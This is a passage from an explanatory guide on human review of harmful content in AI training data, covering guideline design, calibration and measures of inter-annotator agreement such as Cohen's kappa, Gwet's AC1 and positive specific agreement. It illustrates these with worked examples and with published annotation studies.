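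Balagopalan and colleagues suggest that people give the benefit of the doubt when a "yes" might harm someone. People may be less reluctant to delete an anonymous web page from a corpus than to accuse a neighbour of keeping an unsuitable dog. The researchers also picked items in which at least one feature was arguably present, so the gap would probably be smaller in an ordinary dataset, where most items are clearly harmless. The effect is relevant to screening text but is unlikely to be the largest source of error.

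The choice between feature labels and rule labels matters more if the labels are used to train a filter. Models trained on feature labels wrongly flagged more items than models trained on rule labels. For comments, switching a small model from feature labels to rule labels raised its accuracy by about 5.5 points, while using a larger model with feature labels raised it by about 2 points. Results for comments varied considerably between training runs, so the exact figures are unreliable.

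Balagopalan and colleagues use "descriptive" for any question about what an item contains, so they count both kinds of guidelines in the hate speech experiment as descriptive. In their view, asking whether a post meets the criteria for hate speech is a question about what the post contains, not about whether it breaks a policy.

Balagopalan and colleagues tested only rules that content could break by having a single feature, whereas Hou's and Cisco's rules require every element to be present. But for 11 of the 12 features tested, people said the feature was present more often when they had not seen the rule, so software that combined separate answers about each feature would probably flag too much under either kind of rule. A sensible form would show the reviewer the whole rule, ask for a decision, and then ask which elements were present.

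### Does better wording help?

Longer definitions are not necessarily better. In *Definitional Sensitivity in Media Bias Detection*, Wessel, Spinde and colleagues (2026) ran a randomised test in which 354 people in the United States each rated six news articles for four types of bias. The study covers bias rather than harm, but few experiments isolate the effect of a definition so well. For each type of bias, the researchers wrote a short and a long definition of each of three concepts, and gave every participant one of the six.

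Ratings depended on which concept the definition used. For "linguistic bias", they averaged 3.77 on a six-point scale when the definition was about biased word choice, 3.40 when it was about grammar that shifts responsibility, and 2.97 when it was about demeaning labels. The definition's length made a small difference for linguistic bias and no detectable difference for the other three types. Participants rated all 24 definitions as about equally clear, so their clarity ratings could not have predicted the effect.

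Agreement among people given the same definition was low, and longer definitions raised it only from 0.35 to 0.40 on a scale where 1 is perfect. Detailed guidelines produced a large gain in the hate speech experiment, and one likely reason for the difference is that Wessel and colleagues deliberately used the extra words to explain the same concept more fully, while good guidelines use them to settle cases that reviewers would otherwise decide differently. The question was also different, because participants rated whether an article was biased "in my opinion", which invites them to follow their own views.

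Tests on AI models support this. *To Jev or Not?* (2026) compared the labels that hate speech classifiers produced with and without a dataset's own definition. Between 2.8% and 27.9% of the labels changed. One model changed 19.1% of its labels, yet its overall score moved by only 0.7 points because corrections and new mistakes nearly cancelled out. A team that looked only at the score would conclude that the definition made no difference. People may respond to definitions differently, but a team can easily run a similar check on human reviewers by comparing their decisions on each item before and after a change in wording.

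People can disagree about how to apply even a very detailed rule. Four human annotators used Cisco's full documents to label 392 test conversations. Berlin and Swanda report that three of them failed to agree in about 2% of conversations for hate speech, 4% for harassment and 30% for non-violent crime. A single topic could explain most of the non-violent crime figure. About 100 conversations resembled a question about how to download a copyrighted film for free, and three of the four annotators did not flag it, even though the document lists piracy.

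Berlin and Swanda argue that people can't keep such a long document in mind. That is plausible, but the annotators may also have remembered the rule and found it silly. Berlin and Swanda make the case for having AI models do the labelling instead, and do not test which explanation is right. Either way, putting one line about piracy at the top of the form might have helped more than adding another hundred lines at the end.

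### What to do with borderline items

Some items remain doubtful under any rule, so a form should include a third option, like "uncertain" in the crisis video project. Without it, guesses look the same as firm decisions in the records. The review *Combating Toxic Language* (2025) describes an earlier labelling scheme with the options "normal", "offensive" and "undecided".

A rule needs a default for unclear cases, because someone must still decide them. For *Understanding LLM Behavior When Encountering User-Supplied Harmful Content in Harmless Tasks* (2026), two annotators judged AI models' answers. Fewer than 1% were ambiguous. After discussing these, the annotators labelled them non-harmful, which the researchers describe as the more conservative approach. Cisco's "high conservatism" likewise means flagging a conversation only when every required element is unmistakable.

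The word "conservative" is best avoided in removal criteria because it is ambiguous. "Be conservative" can mean keeping a document when in doubt, but many people who clean training data would take it to mean removing the document. "If you are still unsure after reading the whole document, keep it" is clearer. If 5% of a million documents are doubtful, the default determines whether 50,000 documents are kept. The choice of default should depend on how the harm of keeping a bad document compares with the harm of losing a good one.

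Even with a clear default for doubtful cases, people must judge which cases are doubtful. Berlin and Swanda found that AI models given the same instruction about caution resolved the same edge cases differently, depending on how suspiciously they treated the user. Human reviewers probably differ in the same way. It may help if reviewers identify the kind of doubt they have. A reviewer who can't tell whether a threat is a song lyric could look it up, while one who understands the text but finds that the rule doesn't cover it should report the gap.

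### Practice and revision

Most careful projects have reviewers practise before the real work begins. In this step, called calibration, several people usually label the same small batch, compare their answers and discuss the differences.

Projects differ in what they compare annotators' labels with. For *ImpliHateVid* (2025), a dataset of hateful videos, experts first labelled 50 videos, 30 of them hateful. Four student annotators then labelled the same videos and went over their mistakes with the experts. In *Directed Social Regard* (2026), which studies how online texts portray people and topics, annotators and researchers held discussion sessions without an answer key, refining the definitions together as they worked through difficult cases. The *ToxiREX* team ran trials of only five threads each and also used them to improve the labelling software.

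The *HarmThoughts* team tested 12 candidate annotators, mainly on pairs of labels that are easy to confuse, and accepted the 8 who scored above 60%. The annotators labelled their first sentences independently, then met the researchers to resolve disagreements, tighten definitions and write rules for borderline cases. This order is important because once annotators have discussed the labels, nobody can tell how far they would have agreed on their own.

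Disagreement doesn't always mean the rule needs rewriting. Oesterling and colleagues distinguish three causes: people may misunderstand the task, the policy may be ambiguous, or people may hold different values. They studied 350 chatbot conversations, each rated for safety by 123 people, and inferred from the ratings what each person seemed to be reacting to. Some raters marked a conversation unsafe because of what the user wrote, although the task was to judge only the chatbot's reply. Clearer instructions could fix that. Others objected when the chatbot changed the subject instead of refusing, and the policy was unclear on this point. When people understand a policy but reject it, training them further won't make them sincerely agree, so the team has to decide whose view the rule should follow.

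Disagreements among Berlin and Swanda's four human annotators show how to tell a faulty rule from a misapplied one. One annotator did not flag a request for a post calling disabled people a burden on the economy, although the written criteria list nearly the same sentence as hate speech. That error should be discussed with the annotator. Only one of the four flagged a request for an article claiming that the death toll of the Armenian genocide was grossly inflated. The criteria covered the glorification of hate but not the denial of genocide, so the rule itself was incomplete.

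When the removal criteria change, decisions made under the old version go out of date. If a team adds genocide denial to its criteria in the third week, it has to search the items from the first two weeks again, or part of the dataset will have been filtered under the old rule.

### Agreement in the Myanmar project

Nkemelu, Shah and colleagues (2022) describe a calibration in unusual detail in *Tackling Hate Speech in Low-resource Languages with Context Experts*. Before Myanmar's 2020 election, they worked with eight Burmese speakers living in the country to find hate speech in Facebook posts. They wanted to train a classifier rather than clean a corpus, but the reviewers faced the same kind of decision.

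The team combined the United Nations' definition of hate speech with Facebook's list of protected characteristics. It added exclusions, such as attacks on government policy, and examples of what did and did not count as hate speech. "The Burmese military is corrupt!" did not count, because the military is not a protected group. Lawyers in Yangon then reviewed the guidelines. They asked for a complete list of protected characteristics, because a few examples left too much to the annotators' judgment. They also asked for a clear statement that criticism of a politician's decisions or ideology was allowed, and pointed out that whether a post is "demeaning" depends partly on who reads it. The team could not resolve this last problem in the guidelines, so it relied on the annotators' knowledge of the country.

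The eight annotators worked in four pairs. On each of four days, both members of a pair labelled the same 100 posts independently, then discussed their disagreements on a call with the person who had trained them. Average agreement rose from 68.75% on the first day to 93% on the fourth.

This rise in agreement looks much less impressive given how few "yes" labels there were by the end. The annotators answered "yes", meaning hate speech, for 286 of 800 labels on the first day and only 43 on the fourth. When nearly every label is "no", two people agree most of the time by chance. If the annotators had assigned the same numbers of "yes" and "no" labels at random, they would have agreed on about 59% of posts on the first day and about 90% on the fourth. Actual agreement was about 10 percentage points higher than that on the first day and 3 points higher on the fourth. Kappa calculated from these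 averages rises only from about 0.24 to about 0.31.

Nkemelu and colleagues chose percentage agreement because kappa can be very low when harmful posts are rare, even if two people almost always agree. That is a fair objection to kappa, but percentage agreement can be high even when two people disagree about every harmful post. On the fourth day, one annotator found 2 hateful posts in a batch and the partner found none, so their agreement was 98% even though they hadn't agreed on a single hateful post.

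The number of "yes" labels dropped to 48 on the second day, straight after the first discussions, even though the team had put the posts in random order and the batches should have been broadly similar. The annotators may have learned the exclusions and stopped flagging ordinary political abuse. The share of hateful posts across the whole dataset, about 4%, fits this explanation. So do the first day's labels, when one annotator marked 59 posts as hateful and the partner only 13 of the same 100, which means at least one of them was misapplying the guidelines to many posts.

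But the annotators may also have learned that "no" leads to shorter discussions. Díaz, Kivlichan and colleagues (2022) note in *CrowdWorkSheets* that crowdworkers tend to see the people who set the task as better informed, and try to judge as those people would instead of resolving ambiguities. The trainer joined the calls in Myanmar to stop a pair from being consistently wrong together. This was a useful safeguard, but it also gave everyone the same authority to agree with. Nkemelu and colleagues do not report a comparison with labels that outsiders had settled beforehand, so we can't distinguish better judgement from conformity using the figures.

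A prescriptive rule is meant to produce some conformity, but reviewers should conform to the written text and not to a confident partner. A team could test whether they do by changing the pairs for the last practice batch. If reviewers who have never discussed a post together still agree, they have probably learned the guidelines. If agreement drops, each pair has developed its own habits. The team could also hide some posts with settled answers in each batch to check whether reviewers still find the hateful ones. Those posts would need to include plenty of clear "yes" cases, because otherwise a reviewer who answered "no" to everything would do very well.

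## How is consistency between reviewers measured?

The Myanmar reviewers finished their practice rounds with 93% agreement but a kappa of only about 0.31 on the same labels. Gaps like this are normal when harmful content is rare.

Suppose two reviewers, A and B, independently read the same 1,000 documents. Each flags 20 as harmful, and 10 of the flags coincide.

| | B flags | B keeps | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
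| A flags | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| A keeps | 10 | 970 | 980 |
| Total | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |

Raw agreement is the share of documents on which both reviewers made the same decision, here (10 + 970) / 1,000 = 98%. Nearly all of it comes from the 970 documents that both kept, most of which were probably recipes, match reports and other text that nobody would flag. If A and B had each flagged the same number of documents as before but none in common, raw agreement would still be 96%.

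Positive specific agreement leaves out the documents that both reviewers kept. It is twice the number of joint flags divided by the two reviewers' total flags, which for A and B is 2 × 10 / (20 + 20) = 0.50. When one of them flags a document, there is a 50% chance that the other flagged it too. Vanbelle, Engelhart and Blix (2025), in *Measuring Agreement in Diagnostics*, show that raw agreement is an average of this figure and the matching figure for "keep" decisions, weighted by how common each label is. For A and B, agreement on harmful documents has a weight of 2%.

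### Correcting for chance

Two people who flagged documents at random would still agree on most of them. Cohen's kappa, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960, allows for this:

kappa = (Po − Pe) / (1 − Pe)

Po is the raw agreement and Pe is the agreement expected by chance, which assumes that each reviewer flags documents at random but at their usual rate. A and B would then both flag 0.02 × 0.02 = 0.0004 of the documents and both keep 0.98 × 0.98 = 0.9604, so Pe is 0.9608. Kappa is (0.98 − 0.9608) / (1 − 0.9608), or about 0.49.

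Vanbelle and colleagues find kappa easier to understand in terms of disagreements. Random flagging would produce about 39 disagreements in the 1,000 documents. A and B disagreed on 20, which is 51% of that number, so kappa is the remaining 49%, or 0.49.

Fleiss' kappa measures agreement among three or more reviewers, corrected for chance. It uses the share of reviewer pairs who agree on each document, so a document that two people flag and one keeps has one agreeing pair out of three. The agreement expected by chance is Pe = p² + (1 − p)², where p is the share of all reviewers' decisions that are flags. Every document must have the same number of reviewers.

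Krippendorff's alpha is 1 − Do / De, where Do is the observed disagreement and De the disagreement expected by chance. It can handle missing labels, which helps when some documents have two reviewers and others five. A team can also count some disagreements as worse than others, such as "harmless" against "severe" on a four-point scale. For two reviewers with complete data, alpha only approximately equals Cohen's kappa, because alpha pools the two reviewers' flags and adds a small correction for sample size, according to the formulas in Vanbelle and colleagues. James (2026) writes in *Counting on Consensus*, a guide to these measures, that the two are equal in this case. For A and B, all three measures come to 0.49.

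The statistician Kilem Gwet proposed AC1 as an alternative. It has the same form as kappa but a different chance term. For yes-or-no labels, that term is Pe = 2p(1 − p). For A and B it is 0.0392, so AC1 is (0.98 − 0.0392) / (1 − 0.0392), or about 0.98.

Menzner and Leidner (2026), in *Multi-Label Agreement*, point out that for yes-or-no labels, Gwet's estimate of chance agreement is exactly 1 minus the estimate used in Fleiss' kappa. As harmful content becomes rarer, Fleiss' estimate therefore approaches 1, while Gwet's approaches 0. *High Agreement and High Prevalence* (2017) adds that Gwet's estimate can never exceed 0.5, even if some reviewers label at random.

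### When harm is rare

The next table compares A and B with two people who each flag 20 documents at random. The random pair would have 0.4 flagged documents in common on average.

| Measure | What it shows | A and B | Random flagging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw agreement | Share of documents with the same decision | 98% | 96% |
| Cohen's kappa, Fleiss' kappa, Krippendorff's alpha | Share of the disagreement expected by chance that the reviewers avoided | 0.49 | 0 |
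| AC1 | Agreement above a baseline that is low when nearly all labels are the same | 0.98 | 0.96 |
| Positive specific agreement | How often a flag from one reviewer has a matching flag from the other | 0.50 | 0.02 |

A and B could have scored almost as high on AC1 without reading the documents. With 20 flags each, they would have scored at least 0.96 even with no flags in common. Menzner and Leidner found the same pattern when they simulated annotators who assigned a label at random to 20% of items. AC1 averaged 0.53, while a pooled kappa stayed close to 0.

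AC1 still has some merit, since two reviewers who both keep a cake recipe have probably recognised it as harmless rather than agreed by luck. Menzner and Leidner compare such cases to aircraft engineers who go through a checklist of possible defects. Most boxes should stay empty, and it matters that two engineers agree on that. But an engineer who never ticked a box would also agree with a careful colleague almost all the time. People screen training data to find the rare harmful document, so kappa and positive specific agreement are more useful for judging how well they do it.

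Kappa and positive specific agreement (PSA) are close for A and B, at 0.49 and 0.50. With a pooled chance term, kappa equals (PSA − p) / (1 − p), where p is the share of decisions that are flags, so the two are almost the same when p is small. In screening, a low kappa with high raw agreement usually means that the reviewers flagged different documents, though researchers often call this combination a "paradox" and treat kappa as the faulty figure.

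When very few items are harmful, kappa can be low even if reviewers agree on almost all of them. Nkemelu and colleagues give the made-up example of a batch of 100 posts, one of them hateful. One annotator finds it and the other marks every post as harmless. The two agree on 99% of posts but have a kappa of 0.

The first annotator flags one post in 100 and the second flags none, so chance agreement is 0.01 × 0 + 0.99 × 1 = 0.99. This equals the actual agreement, so kappa is 0, as it is whenever one reviewer gives every item the same label and the other doesn't. If the second annotator had flagged that one post too, kappa would have been 1. Because a single decision can move kappa from 0 to 1, it is a poor measure of the annotators' consistency on this batch, and the team needs one with more hateful posts.

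In *Move Fast and Mend Things* (2026), which uses social media commentary to track AI harms, two annotators checked samples from each stage of an automated pipeline and judged most items correct. In some subsets, one annotator chose the dominant label every time, so kappa was 0.000 even though raw agreement and AC1 were high. The researchers attribute the zero to the lopsided labels and take the other two measures as signs of strong reliability. But AC1 would be high in any subset like that, whether or not the annotator who never varied was paying attention.

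Kappa can be low even in a large sample with high raw agreement. In *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation*, Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues (2026) audited Twitter's moderation using 540,000 tweets from a single day in 2022. Three native speakers independently marked scams and adult content in 300,000 of these tweets. Raw agreement was above 97% for both categories. Across eight languages, Fleiss' kappa averaged 0.71 for adult content but only 0.25 for scams, ranging for scams from 0.13 in Indonesian to 0.39 in Arabic.

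Tonneau and colleagues say kappa was low for scams because they are rare and harder to label consistently. The reviewers mostly flagged different tweets. If raw agreement was exactly 97% and kappa was 0.25, they flagged about 2% of tweets as scams, and a second reviewer agreed with a flag about a quarter of the time.

The researchers then checked whether this disagreement affected their results. They had found that Twitter removed scams far more often than hate speech, and this held whether they required one, two or three flags to count a tweet as a scam. A screening team can do a similar check. Although A and B agree on 98% of documents, their team would remove 30 documents if one flag is enough and 10 if both reviewers must agree.

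### Does a reviewer agree with their own earlier labels?

Self-consistency is how often a reviewer gives the same item the same label on a later occasion. Medical researchers call this intra-observer agreement. Vanbelle and colleagues describe a set-up in which one observer assesses the same patients again under identical conditions, so only the time differs. The formulas stay the same, but a reviewer's first and second labels replace A's and B's.

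A screening project could run a repeat-labelling test by mixing some old documents into A's ordinary work a few weeks after the first reading, without announcing it or showing the earlier labels. The gap should be long enough for A to forget the documents, and the criteria must not have changed in the meantime. A random sample of 200 would include only about 4 of the 20 documents that A flagged, so it's better to take all 20 and add 180 that A kept.

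Suppose A now flags 15 of the 20 again, and also 1 of the 180. The labels match on 194 of the 200 documents, or 97%. The 180 documents represent all 980 that A kept, so the one new flag among them counts as about 5.4 flags in calculating positive specific agreement. The result is 2 × 15 / (20 + 20.4), or about 0.74. This estimate is rough because it depends a lot on that one document.

Reviewer A agrees more with their own earlier labels (0.74) than with reviewer B's labels (0.50). This suggests the two disagree partly because they waver over borderline documents and partly because they have different standards. Discussing the criteria could bring their standards closer. If A's self-consistency were also 0.50, the team should first check whether A is tired or the criteria are too vague for even one person to apply consistently.

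The direction of the changes matters too. Vanbelle and colleagues note that researchers often assume in repeat studies that the order of the two assessments makes no difference. If A flagged 20 documents in March and only 8 of the same documents in May, A has probably become more lenient, and a single agreement figure would not show this.

Some papers use "self-consistency" to mean that a reviewer's answers about a single item fit together. In *An Information Retrieval Approach to Building Datasets for Hate Speech Detection*, Rahman, Murthy and colleagues (2021) asked crowdworkers whether a tweet contained derogatory or inciting language and which group it targeted, and then whether it was hateful. The final judgement fitted the earlier answers 94.5% of the time. This is a good way to catch careless answers, and the researchers dropped the 274 tweets that failed. But each worker answered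 all the questions about a tweet in one sitting, so the test can't show whether they would give the same answers a month later.

### Why agreement does not prove correctness

All these measures compare reviewers' labels with other labels, which may also be wrong. A and B flagged 30 different documents between them, and their agreement figures are the same whether all 30 are harmful or only the 10 that both flagged. In the first case, each reviewer missed at least 10 harmful documents. In the second, both reviewers found every harmful document, and each also flagged 10 harmless ones.

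Reviewers can agree perfectly and still miss harmful documents. Suppose 40 of the 1,000 documents are harmful, and 20 of those are written in a slang that neither reviewer knows. Both reviewers flag the other 20 and nothing else. Every agreement measure reaches its maximum, but recall is 50%. The annotators of the Turkish hate speech dataset similarly overlooked the offensive tone of opinions they agreed with.

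Reviewers can also agree because they are following the same bad rule. Two reviewers told to "remove every page that mentions breasts" would rarely disagree, but they would delete advice on breastfeeding and breast cancer. James likewise warns that high agreement can come from oversimplified or biased guidelines, and adds that tight deadlines can also produce it, because hurried people make superficial judgements that may coincide.

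To test correctness, a team needs answers that don't come from the reviewers. Tonneau and colleagues hid four positive examples, which the first author had verified, in each batch of 2,500 tweets. Two were hateful and two were from the other categories. A reviewer who missed any of them had to label the whole batch again. This should catch people who click through without reading, though four examples are far too few to estimate recall.

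The first author also rechecked every tweet that at least one reviewer had labelled hateful. This removes false positives, but a hateful tweet that all three reviewers missed would keep its wrong label. Finding such tweets would require rechecking a sample of those that no reviewer labelled hateful.

### "Moderate" and "substantial"

Reports often describe kappa values in words, usually with a scale that Landis and Koch published in 1977. *Homogeneity score test of AC1 statistics and estimation of common AC1* lists the ranges: up to 0.20 is "slight", 0.21 to 0.40 "fair", 0.41 to 0.60 "moderate", 0.61 to 0.80 "substantial", and anything higher "almost perfect". Landis and Koch recommended the scale as a guideline but acknowledged that the boundaries were arbitrary, and they didn't base them on how much harmful text a dataset can safely contain.

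The same labels can be described as showing different levels of agreement, depending on the measure. The labels that Rahman and colleagues collected had a raw agreement of 72%, a Fleiss' kappa of 0.16 and an AC1 of 0.58. On the Landis and Koch scale, that kappa is "slight" agreement, and the AC1 would be "moderate". Rahman and colleagues write that AC1 has a similar interpretation to kappa, but *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies* (2025) argues that the two values can't be compared and advises against using the scale for AC1. The low kappa does reflect real disagreement here. The published figures imply that about a fifth of all individual labels were "hateful", and that when one worker called a tweet hateful, another agreed only about a third of the time.

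Prevalence can also change the word used to describe the level of agreement. In another of Menzner and Leidner's simulations, annotators had a 10% chance of getting each decision wrong. Pooled kappa averaged 0.63 when half of the true labels were positive and 0.52 when a fifth were. Their formula gives 0.12 when 2% are positive. Kappa therefore falls from "substantial" to "slight" even though the error rate stays the same. AC1 rises from 0.65 to 0.77 over the same range.

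The low kappa in the last case is fair, because the annotators' work is much worse for removing harmful documents. With 2% prevalence and a 10% error rate, they would flag almost 12% of all documents, and about 84% of those flags would be false. However, a fixed target such as 0.6 is far harder to reach in a dataset with little harmful content, and kappas from datasets with different prevalence aren't directly comparable.

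A and B's kappa of 0.49, which counts as "moderate", is also imprecise because they flagged only 30 of the 1,000 documents between them. If the documents are a random sample from a larger dataset, the 95% confidence interval for kappa is roughly 0.3 to 0.7, which spans "fair" to "substantial".

Describing overall agreement in reassuring terms can also hide disagreement about particular harms. For *Harm is not Universal* (2026), Xu, Thieme and colleagues collected 2,400 AI-generated images of blind people and people with dwarfism, and defined six harmful kinds of portrayal for each community. Three experts labelled 100 randomly chosen images per community. For the choice between safe and unsafe, kappa was 0.65 for images of blind people and 0.97 for images of people with dwarfism. The researchers described this as "substantial to near-perfect agreement" and had a single expert label each image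 in the full dataset.

Xu and colleagues also published results for each harm, and these are much less reassuring. Experts had 97% raw agreement on whether an image portrayed adults with dwarfism as children, but kappa and positive specific agreement were both only 0.22. For incorrect walking sticks in the images of blind people, raw agreement was 96%, but kappa and positive specific agreement were both 0. Kappa could not be calculated for four of the six harms in the dwarfism set because they never appeared in the sample. The overall 0.97 doesn't show this because it depends mostly on one easy question, whether the image shows anyone with dwarfism at all. It supports using one expert for the safe-or-unsafe label in that set, but not for the rarer harms.

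### What a screening report should state

The most useful thing a team can publish is a table of four counts: items flagged by both reviewers, by only A, by only B, and by neither. Readers can use these counts to calculate every measure in this section and to see patterns that the measures don't show. Suppose A had flagged only 10 documents and B had flagged 30, including all of A's. Raw agreement, kappa, AC1 and positive specific agreement would be the same as before to two decimal places, even though B flagged three times as many documents as A. With three or more reviewers, the team can publish the number of items with no flags, one flag, two flags and so on, along with each reviewer's total.

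Readers also need to know how the team chose the items. If it included extra harmful ones, as in the repeat-labelling test above, the agreement figures don't apply directly to the full dataset. The report should also state whether the reviewers worked independently and whether the labels date from before any discussion or adjudication.

Reporting only "kappa = 0.7" is not enough, because several formulas are called kappa. Menzner and Leidner recommend choosing the main measure in advance, so that nobody picks the most flattering one afterwards, and reporting it with raw agreement, the frequency of each label and a confidence interval. James cites Klie and colleagues, who analysed 591 datasets and found that many papers report kappa without accounting for uneven label frequencies or sample size.

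If the team ran a repeat-labelling test or hid items with known answers, it should give the number of items and the results. If it did neither, it should say so. A and B's team could cover this in a few sentences: "Before any discussion, two reviewers independently read 1,000 randomly chosen documents. Each flagged 20, including 10 that both flagged (Cohen's kappa 0.49, 95% interval about 0.3 to 0.7). We did not test self-consistency or check the documents that neither reviewer flagged."

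## How far do reviewers agree, and why do they differ?

Agreement figures published in 2025 and 2026 range from about 0.2 to just over 0.8, so reviewers A and B, with a kappa of 0.49, would be roughly in the middle. Most of the projects that reported these figures, like the one in Myanmar, labelled data for classifiers instead of cleaning a corpus.

*Paved with True Intents* (Ferrao, Müller-Hof and colleagues, 2026) asked people whether difficult chatbot prompts were harmful. *Whose View of Safety?* (Rastogi, Teh and colleagues, 2025) showed AI-generated images to 637 people from 30 demographic groups and asked how harmful each was. Its dataset is called DIVE. *Automatic Evaluation of Mental Health Stigma in Online Communication* (Baes, Kang and colleagues, 2026) looked for stigma in news stories and Reddit posts. *How Annotation Trains Annotators* (Markiewicz, Bajcar and colleagues, 2026)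 had people identify manipulation techniques, such as flattery, in AI-generated dialogues aimed at teenagers.

| Study | Task | Reviewers | Sample | Statistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rastogi and colleagues | Rate the harm in an AI-generated image from 1 to 5 | 637 people, 20 to 30 per image | 1,000 images with their prompts | Krippendorff's alpha 0.24 |
| Markiewicz and colleagues | Pick out any of 20 manipulation techniques | 25 people, 5 per dialogue | 150 dialogues, labelled twice | Krippendorff's alpha 0.32, then 0.33 |
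| Baes and colleagues | Decide whether a text stigmatises mental illness | 3 psychology researchers, one replaced between rounds | 120 texts, then 150 | AC1 0.62, then 0.22 |
| Tonneau and colleagues | Sort tweets in eight languages into hateful, offensive or neutral | 36 native speakers, 3 per tweet | 540,000 tweets | Fleiss' kappa 0.50 |
| Ferrao and colleagues | Decide whether a borderline prompt is harmful | At least 2 people per prompt | 225 prompts | Cohen's kappa 0.55 |
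| *HarmThoughts* | Give each sentence of a model's reasoning one of 16 labels | 8 people who had passed a test, in two groups of 4 | 359 and 332 sentences | Fleiss' kappa 0.74 and 0.80 |
| Li and colleagues | Sort short videos by type of harm | 10 people who had helped define the types | 1,600 videos | Fleiss' kappa 0.82 (0.79 for implicit harm) |

The figures in the table can't show that people agree more easily about videos than about prompts, partly because the projects chose their items so differently. Ferrao and colleagues picked prompts that a classifier scored as borderline, with a predicted probability of harm between 0.35 and 0.65. Rastogi and colleagues started from over 6,000 images that each had six earlier judgements, and gave priority to those with a three-three split, which made low agreement almost inevitable. Li and colleagues removed videos that were too explicit or too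 simple, which probably lowered agreement, but also removed blurred and inaudible ones, which probably raised it.

The studies differed just as much in training. Li's ten annotators had completed three rounds of training before they collected the videos, and they knew what their colleagues meant by each category. A new team working from the same document might not reach agreement of 0.82. Rastogi and colleagues wanted people's own views rather than rulings under a policy.

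The table also mixes statistics. On the 150 stigma texts, the two reviewers who had also worked on the earlier round had an AC1 of 0.49, but Cohen's kappa for the same labels is only 0.23. Tonneau's 0.50 is a poor guide to agreement on hate. Only about 0.3% of tweets in the random samples were hateful and far more were offensive, so the figure mostly reflects agreement on what is offensive.

Comparisons within a single project are more useful for finding out why reviewers differ. The wording of the guidelines is one of several causes.

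### Ambiguous items

Some items would divide any group of reviewers, and *Hatemoji* (2021) gives a rare estimate of how many. The researchers wrote 3,930 short test cases about hate expressed with emoji, and three trained annotators labelled all of them. In 289 cases, or 7%, the annotators disagreed or at least one of them marked the case as unrealistic. The researchers then interviewed each annotator to find out whether the case was flawed or the annotator had made a mistake. They judged 119 of the 289 cases ambiguous or unrealistic and replaced them. Presumably most of the other 170 resulted from annotators' mistakes.

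The final kappa of 0.85 applies to the set after these replacements. A team that screens web text has to judge ambiguous documents as they are, so it should expect lower agreement. It will probably also find more ambiguity, since the researchers wrote their test cases to have clear answers.

Prompts can also be ambiguous because the user's intention is hidden. A request for a story about a chemist could come from a novelist or from someone who wants the recipe. Ferrao and colleagues asked annotators to write one sentence on what the user was trying to achieve, and to choose between "completely safe", "uncertain safe", "uncertain harmful" and "completely harmful". When people disagreed, they usually chose neighbouring options. The written sentence is worth asking for in a screening project, because it shows whether two reviewers understood the text differently or only disagreed about the harm.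 More detailed rules can only help with disagreements about harm.

### Background and experience

In DIVE, the probability that a randomly chosen woman would give an image a higher harm score than a randomly chosen man was 0.55, where 0.5 means no difference. It was 0.57 for Black raters compared with white raters, and 0.503 for the youngest generation compared with the oldest. The last difference is statistically significant with 32,000 responses but too small to matter.

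Groups differed more over particular images than these averages suggest. Rastogi and colleagues simulated small review panels by repeatedly drawing five ratings from one group and five from everyone else. South Asian, Latino and Black panels each flagged between 24 and 28 of the 450 images about bias that the other raters would probably have passed. White panels missed 17 that the others would have flagged. The images were chosen for being divisive, and within this set the make-up of a panel could reverse the decision on about one bias image in 20.

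In *Are we chasing ghosts?*, Tsirmpas and Pavlopoulos (2026) looked for similar patterns in four existing collections. Two were from DICES, in which at least 70 people rated the safety of each chatbot conversation. They measured polarisation, which is high when ratings form separate clusters, such as many 1s and many 5s. They then checked whether grouping raters by a characteristic such as gender explained the clusters better than random groups of the same sizes. Gender and race consistently did. The differences also grew with the distance between groups, for instance between non-religious and very religious people.

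In the two collections with only about five raters per comment, some polarisation remained however the researchers grouped people, possibly because five people are too few. In DICES they could always find a group without polarisation, but it isn't hard to find three people who agree among 70. They estimate that reliable results need up to 20 raters per item, far more than the two or three in a typical screening. Pooling many items doesn't solve this, because differences between groups can cancel out. If women object to one comment and men to another, both groups may flag the same number.

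Background also poorly predicts how an individual will rate a text. In *Who and What?*, Maurer, Linde and Lapesa (2026) analysed four datasets of harmful language using the characteristics of both the annotators and the texts. In two of the datasets, no personal characteristic had a reliable effect by itself once the analysis allowed for some annotators being stricter than others. Combinations of characteristics mattered more. In one dataset, hateful words raised older annotators' ratings more than younger annotators' ratings. In another, older annotators gave lower ratings than younger ones among conservatives but higher ratings among liberals.

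Even these effects may not carry over to a new team. Maurer and colleagues randomly split the 4,309 annotators of a third dataset into two similar groups, and only about half of the effects appeared in both. In the fourth dataset, the most dependable predictors of a person's rating were whether they were fine with seeing the comment and whether they thought it should be removed, but both of these are close to the rating itself.

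Knowledge of the subject may improve agreement more than demographic balance does. Markiewicz's psychologists and communication experts had an alpha of 0.38 in the first round, compared with 0.29 for the teenagers, parents and teachers. Tonneau's three reviewers of English tweets from around the world reached a kappa of 0.42. Four other teams, each reviewing tweets from one country (the United States, India, Nigeria or Kenya), reached between 0.51 and 0.64. Familiarity with local speech is a likely reason, though each team had only three people and read different tweets.

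### Screen layout and order

In *Annotation Sensitivity*, Kern, Eckman and colleagues (2023) randomly assigned 917 people to five versions of a labelling task. The versions had the same definitions and the same 3,000 tweets, and differed only in the arrangement of the two questions. Three people labelled each tweet in each version.

| Arrangement | Labelled as hate speech | Labelled as offensive |
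|---|---|---|
| Both questions on one screen | 26.8% | 51.6% |
| Two screens per tweet, hate first | 29.6% | 58.8% |
| Two screens per tweet, offence first | 28.2% | 58.5% |
| All tweets for hate, then all for offence | 33.5% | 54.4% |
| All tweets for offence, then all for hate | 31.8% | 59.0% |

Reviewers applied a quarter more hate labels under the fourth arrangement than under the first. Kern and colleagues suspect that the single screen is the most common arrangement in practice because it needs the fewest clicks. It also produced the fewest labels of both kinds, so a team that asks reviewers to tick all the harms that apply from a long list may be missing some. The experiment can't show which arrangement gave the most accurate labels, since nobody knew the right answers.

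Kern and colleagues also compared the majority labels each arrangement produced for the same tweets. For hate speech, alpha between arrangements was only 0.48 to 0.60. Some of that disagreement would have occurred even with identical arrangements, because different people labelled the tweets in each one. A sixth group repeating one of the arrangements would have shown how much.

Agreement also depends on the type of answer reviewers are asked to give. In *Data-Driven and Participatory Approaches toward Neuro-Inclusive AI* (2025), annotators looking for hostility towards autistic people agreed most when they answered yes or no, and pairs of annotators agreed least when they had to compare sentences.

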